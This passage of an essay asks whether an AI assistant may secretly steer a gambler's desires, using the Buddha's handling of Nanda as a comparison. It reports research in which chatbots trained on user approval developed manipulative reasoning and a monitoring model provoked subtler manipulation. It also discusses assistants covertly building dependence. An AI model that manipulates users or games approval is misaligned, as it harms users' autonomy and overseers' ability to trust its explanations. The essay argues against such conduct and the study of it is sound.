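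The prize was also conditional. To win the nymphs, Nanda had to guard his senses and live with restraint, and he still needed these habits after he gave up the nymphs. Marek likewise has to go to bed early and run, and he keeps his health and his mornings whatever happens to the table. An intervention that only deleted his wish to bet would not teach him these habits.

Nanda was also free to drop the bargain without penalty, and in the poem he did. Marek can turn off the table whenever he likes.

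Finally, nobody can offer Marek a life free from influence. Betting companies send him free bets just before kick-off. If he asks the assistant how his team did, it will affect him whether it mentions the odds or leaves them out. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems will change their users' preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and that ignoring this doesn't prevent it. If somebody is going to shape Marek's desires anyway, it seems perverse to forbid this only to the people who want him to be free.

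The case is good, and its point about freedom explains why the Buddha and the companion app seem so different, but the case has weaknesses. Even if influence is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that every kind is permissible. A doctor can't help affecting a patient's mood, but that doesn't permit her to lie about a scan to cheer him up. The betting companies' behaviour is a reason to restrain them or to warn Marek about them, but only a weak reason to do the same.

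Marek's freedom is also only a prediction when the steering starts. Until it comes true, he has a new compulsion and the assistant has more hold over him than before. Nanda was in this state when he came back from heaven, and he could have stayed in it for years. And a person can drop a bargain only if he knows it exists. Nanda knew what he had been promised and by whom, so he recognised the arrangement at once when Ānanda described it. In the secret version, Marek thinks that he likes running and doesn't know there is a bargain to drop.

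### What the Buddha had and an AI lacks

The Buddha's defenders said he could see into Nanda's mind. An assistant has only what Marek types, when he types it and how fast he runs. From this it has to predict whether he will tire of the league table or injure himself trying to stay at the top of it.

A supporter might answer that the Buddha's insight is a religious claim, while the assistant has real knowledge and could gain much more. A system that had followed a hundred thousand gamblers may well predict the results better than any human counsellor. But such a record shows how many men like Marek recovered, and he needs to know whether he will. The sensible way to use such a prediction is to tell Marek the odds, which a gambler is well placed to understand.

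We also have reason to distrust a system's own account of its motives. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on approval from simulated users could write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad. Some of that reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it had become distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded. A chatbot might therefore produce a sincere-looking explanation of why the table is good for Marek when the real cause is that users like him gave it high marks. A teacher who examines his own motives and is satisfied with them can be mistaken in the same way. Using a second AI model to filter out the bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

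An assistant also deals with many people at once. If the Buddha had misjudged Nanda, one monk would have been stuck with a longing for nymphs. If an assistant used the league table on a million gamblers and misjudged one in twenty, fifty thousand people would have a new compulsion. Real systems already carry some risk of this without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, which presents a study of conversations with its model Claude, finds that AI influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases but can steer some users "in ways that distort rather than inform". A summary of the study, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, reports that among 1.5 million conversations, about one in 2,100 had a severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. That is nearly five hundred in every million conversations, though it doesn't show how many people's values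 changed.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personal assistants that target a user's present preferences, because they don't allow for changes in the user or in society. It studies whole populations, whereas Carroll and colleagues model one person at a time. This matters because some effects appear only when many people are involved. One gambler can climb the league table happily, but if every gambler in the town is on it, half of them are in the bottom half. The nymphs don't raise this problem, because Buddhist heavens have enough of them for everyone.

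The supporter can also fairly claim that scale is an advantage. The Buddha treated only Nanda and had nobody to compare him with. A company could offer the table to some gamblers and ordinary advice to others, follow them all for two years and publish the results. It would then know how often the new desire fades, which Nanda's case alone cannot show. But such a trial requires the gamblers' consent, so this advantage supports asking people before steering their desires.

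The company's interests are harder to deal with. It may earn money when Marek opens the app every morning, and it would lose a customer if he outgrew the table. It therefore has a reason to get him hooked, which is the first half of the cure, and to neglect the second half, which is helping him outgrow it. The merchant in the donkey story had a similar reason. Carroll and colleagues note that even a developer who cared only about users' welfare would not know how to avoid all undesirable influence, and that real developers are under economic pressure that often works against users.

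Judging the assistant over a longer period does not solve the problem. If developers train it to do well over a week, it may learn to hook Marek on the table, because the harm comes later and never affects its score. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins attention today but loses trust over time. If developers train the assistant to do well over a year, it could learn to plan the whole cure or, equally, a dependence that takes months to build.

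A supporter can reply that therapists are paid too, and nobody thinks this makes therapy wrong. The company could charge the same whether or not Marek looks at the table. It could also set an end date that only Marek can extend, and let an outside body inspect the results. These improvements would meet several of the conditions that Buddhist tradition suggests for a steerer, and they all work better if Marek knows about them.

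The last difference is about goals. Nanda lived in an order that existed to end craving, and he knew this even if he had not wanted to join it. Marek wants to stop losing money. He may be happy to care about a running league for the rest of his life, as many people do, and may find a life without such enthusiasms rather bleak. The idea that he should outgrow both desires comes from the assistant or whoever designed it.

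If the assistant drops the Buddhist part and aims only at what Marek wants, it loses the best argument for a licence to steer him. It would get him off gambling and leave him with the league table if he likes it. The Buddha, unlike the companion app, aimed to free Nanda from every desire that anyone could use to move him. An assistant that leaves Marek attached to its league table has replaced the betting company's hold over him with its own. Its hold may be much less harmful, but then the defence has to be that running is better for Marek than gambling, which is an ordinary argument that one could put to him.

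If Marek is told and agrees, most of these worries shrink, because he can supply what the assistant doesn't know and choose his own goal. His agreement then justifies the steering, and the story of Nanda adds little. If he isn't told, the story supports the steering less than it seems to, because the Buddha was credited with knowledge and freedom from self-interest that no company can claim. The assistant also can't plead an emergency. A father whose house is on fire has no time to explain, but the assistant has time to ask Marek, since building up a passion for a league table takes weeks and asking takes a minute.

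### Buddhist writers on AI

No published work appears to apply Nanda's story to AI. A few writers have discussed AI in terms of skilful means or a similar idea, but mostly to address other questions.

Travagnin's *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* (2026) comes closest to addressing this question. A *kalyāṇamitra* is a virtuous friend who helps a person towards enlightenment. Travagnin's main example is Xian'er, a robot monk in China. It was developed as a skilful means (*upāya*) to bring visitors to a temple and make Buddhism look modern, but some young practitioners have talked and practised with it as if it were a *kalyāṇamitra*. Travagnin asks why anyone would want an AI as such a friend, and how this would affect spiritual intimacy.

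The distinction between skilful means and a virtuous friend fits Nanda's story because the poem contains both. The trip to heaven is a skilful means, and Ānanda acts as a virtuous friend when he talks Nanda out of the bargain. An AI assistant could follow Ānanda's example without needing to read minds. But Travagnin uses "skilful means" to describe a robot that attracts people to Buddhism, and does not discuss whether an AI may mislead people or steer their desires.

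*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to giving an AI the discretion that skilful teachers have. It includes a prompt based on Buddhist compassion, which asks a model to treat the relief of suffering as the main criterion for interpreting rules and to "remain flexible" in applying them. It adds that compassion should grow with the model's capabilities. Such a prompt may well make a chatbot kinder, but it could also lead the chatbot to conclude that a rule against manipulating people should give way when a gambler is suffering. A more capable chatbot might conclude this more often. The Mahāyāna authors who let bodhisattvas bend rules said that wisdom had to go with compassion, and a line in a prompt can't guarantee that.

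A contributor to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle doubts that wisdom or compassion can be artificial. Asked whether an AI could have a Buddhist ethic of virtue built into it, the writer answers, "Frankly, I think not". If that is right, no AI could qualify as the Buddha did. But the argument may not need so strong a claim, because even if artificial wisdom is possible, Marek would need some way of telling whether his assistant had it.

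*The Xeno Sutra* (2025) addresses a different question, whether a scripture-like text composed by a chatbot can have meaning and value. It states explicitly that the text is fiction produced in role play, not a sutra in any traditional sense. The same caution applies to a chatbot that speaks like a Buddhist teacher, since it can imitate the Buddha's manner of speaking without having anything else that his defenders relied on.

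### What developers and the EU now require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should behave, and both lean towards the open version of Marek's cure.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". It also asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". These two requests conflict in Marek's case only if he hasn't asked for help. Claude could then tell him that it was worried about his betting, much as it may tell a programmer that it disagrees with a proposed fix, but the decision would remain his. Secretly inflaming a rival desire would be hard to reconcile with either request.

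Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because the friend does us good and not because we feel compelled. They list manipulation and encouraging unhealthy patterns among the things people often see as corrosive, and they call paternalism and moralising disrespectful. They therefore seem to want Claude to avoid a league table that works by compulsion, even if the compulsion is meant to be temporary.

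One of their tests can be read in two ways. They write that reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is of a kind that the person "would endorse on reflection". The test protects Marek if this means the person as he is now, thinking it over with the facts in front of him. If it means the person he will have become, it is the last-self test, and the devoted user's reliance on the companion app would pass. The first reading fits the rest of the document better. Their example is a programmer who wants some code without a lesson in how to write it, which is a preference he already has.

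In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that Claude is "central to Anthropic's commercial success", which it considers central to its mission, and admits that Claude may not always live up to the document. Companies that build products on Claude can give it instructions without explaining them, and Claude should generally follow these if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. A fitness company could therefore ask Claude to run a league table. But the more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the company, and companies cannot remove certain protections for users.

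OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". A plan to get Marek hooked on a table and then have him outgrow it is such an agenda unless the plan is his own. In that case the rules leave room for it, because users and developers can change many of a model's default behaviours within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a formal and public framework, so outsiders can at least compare it with what the models do.

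Companies wrote these standards and can rewrite them. The European Union's AI Act is law, but it covers less. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that all these conditions must be met together.

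The secret version of Marek's cure might meet most of the ban's conditions. The assistant hides what it is doing, Marek cannot make an informed decision about a plan he hasn't heard of, and he spends his mornings in a way he would not have chosen. But if the plan works, he ends up healthier and out of debt, which is hard to call significant harm. The ban would probably apply only if the table was likely to injure him or replace one serious compulsion with another.

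Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies to a system with a manipulative effect even if nobody intended it, so good intentions would not protect the company in that case. This is almost the opposite of how the Buddha's defenders reason, since they excuse the Buddha largely because of his intentions. Like them, though, the Act allows a deception if nobody is likely to be badly hurt.

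Article 5 counts significant harm to "another person or group of persons" as well as to the person the system influences. If an AI system deceived a husband into leaving home for his own good, and he was as happy afterwards as Nanda, a court could still consider whether the deception had harmed his wife.
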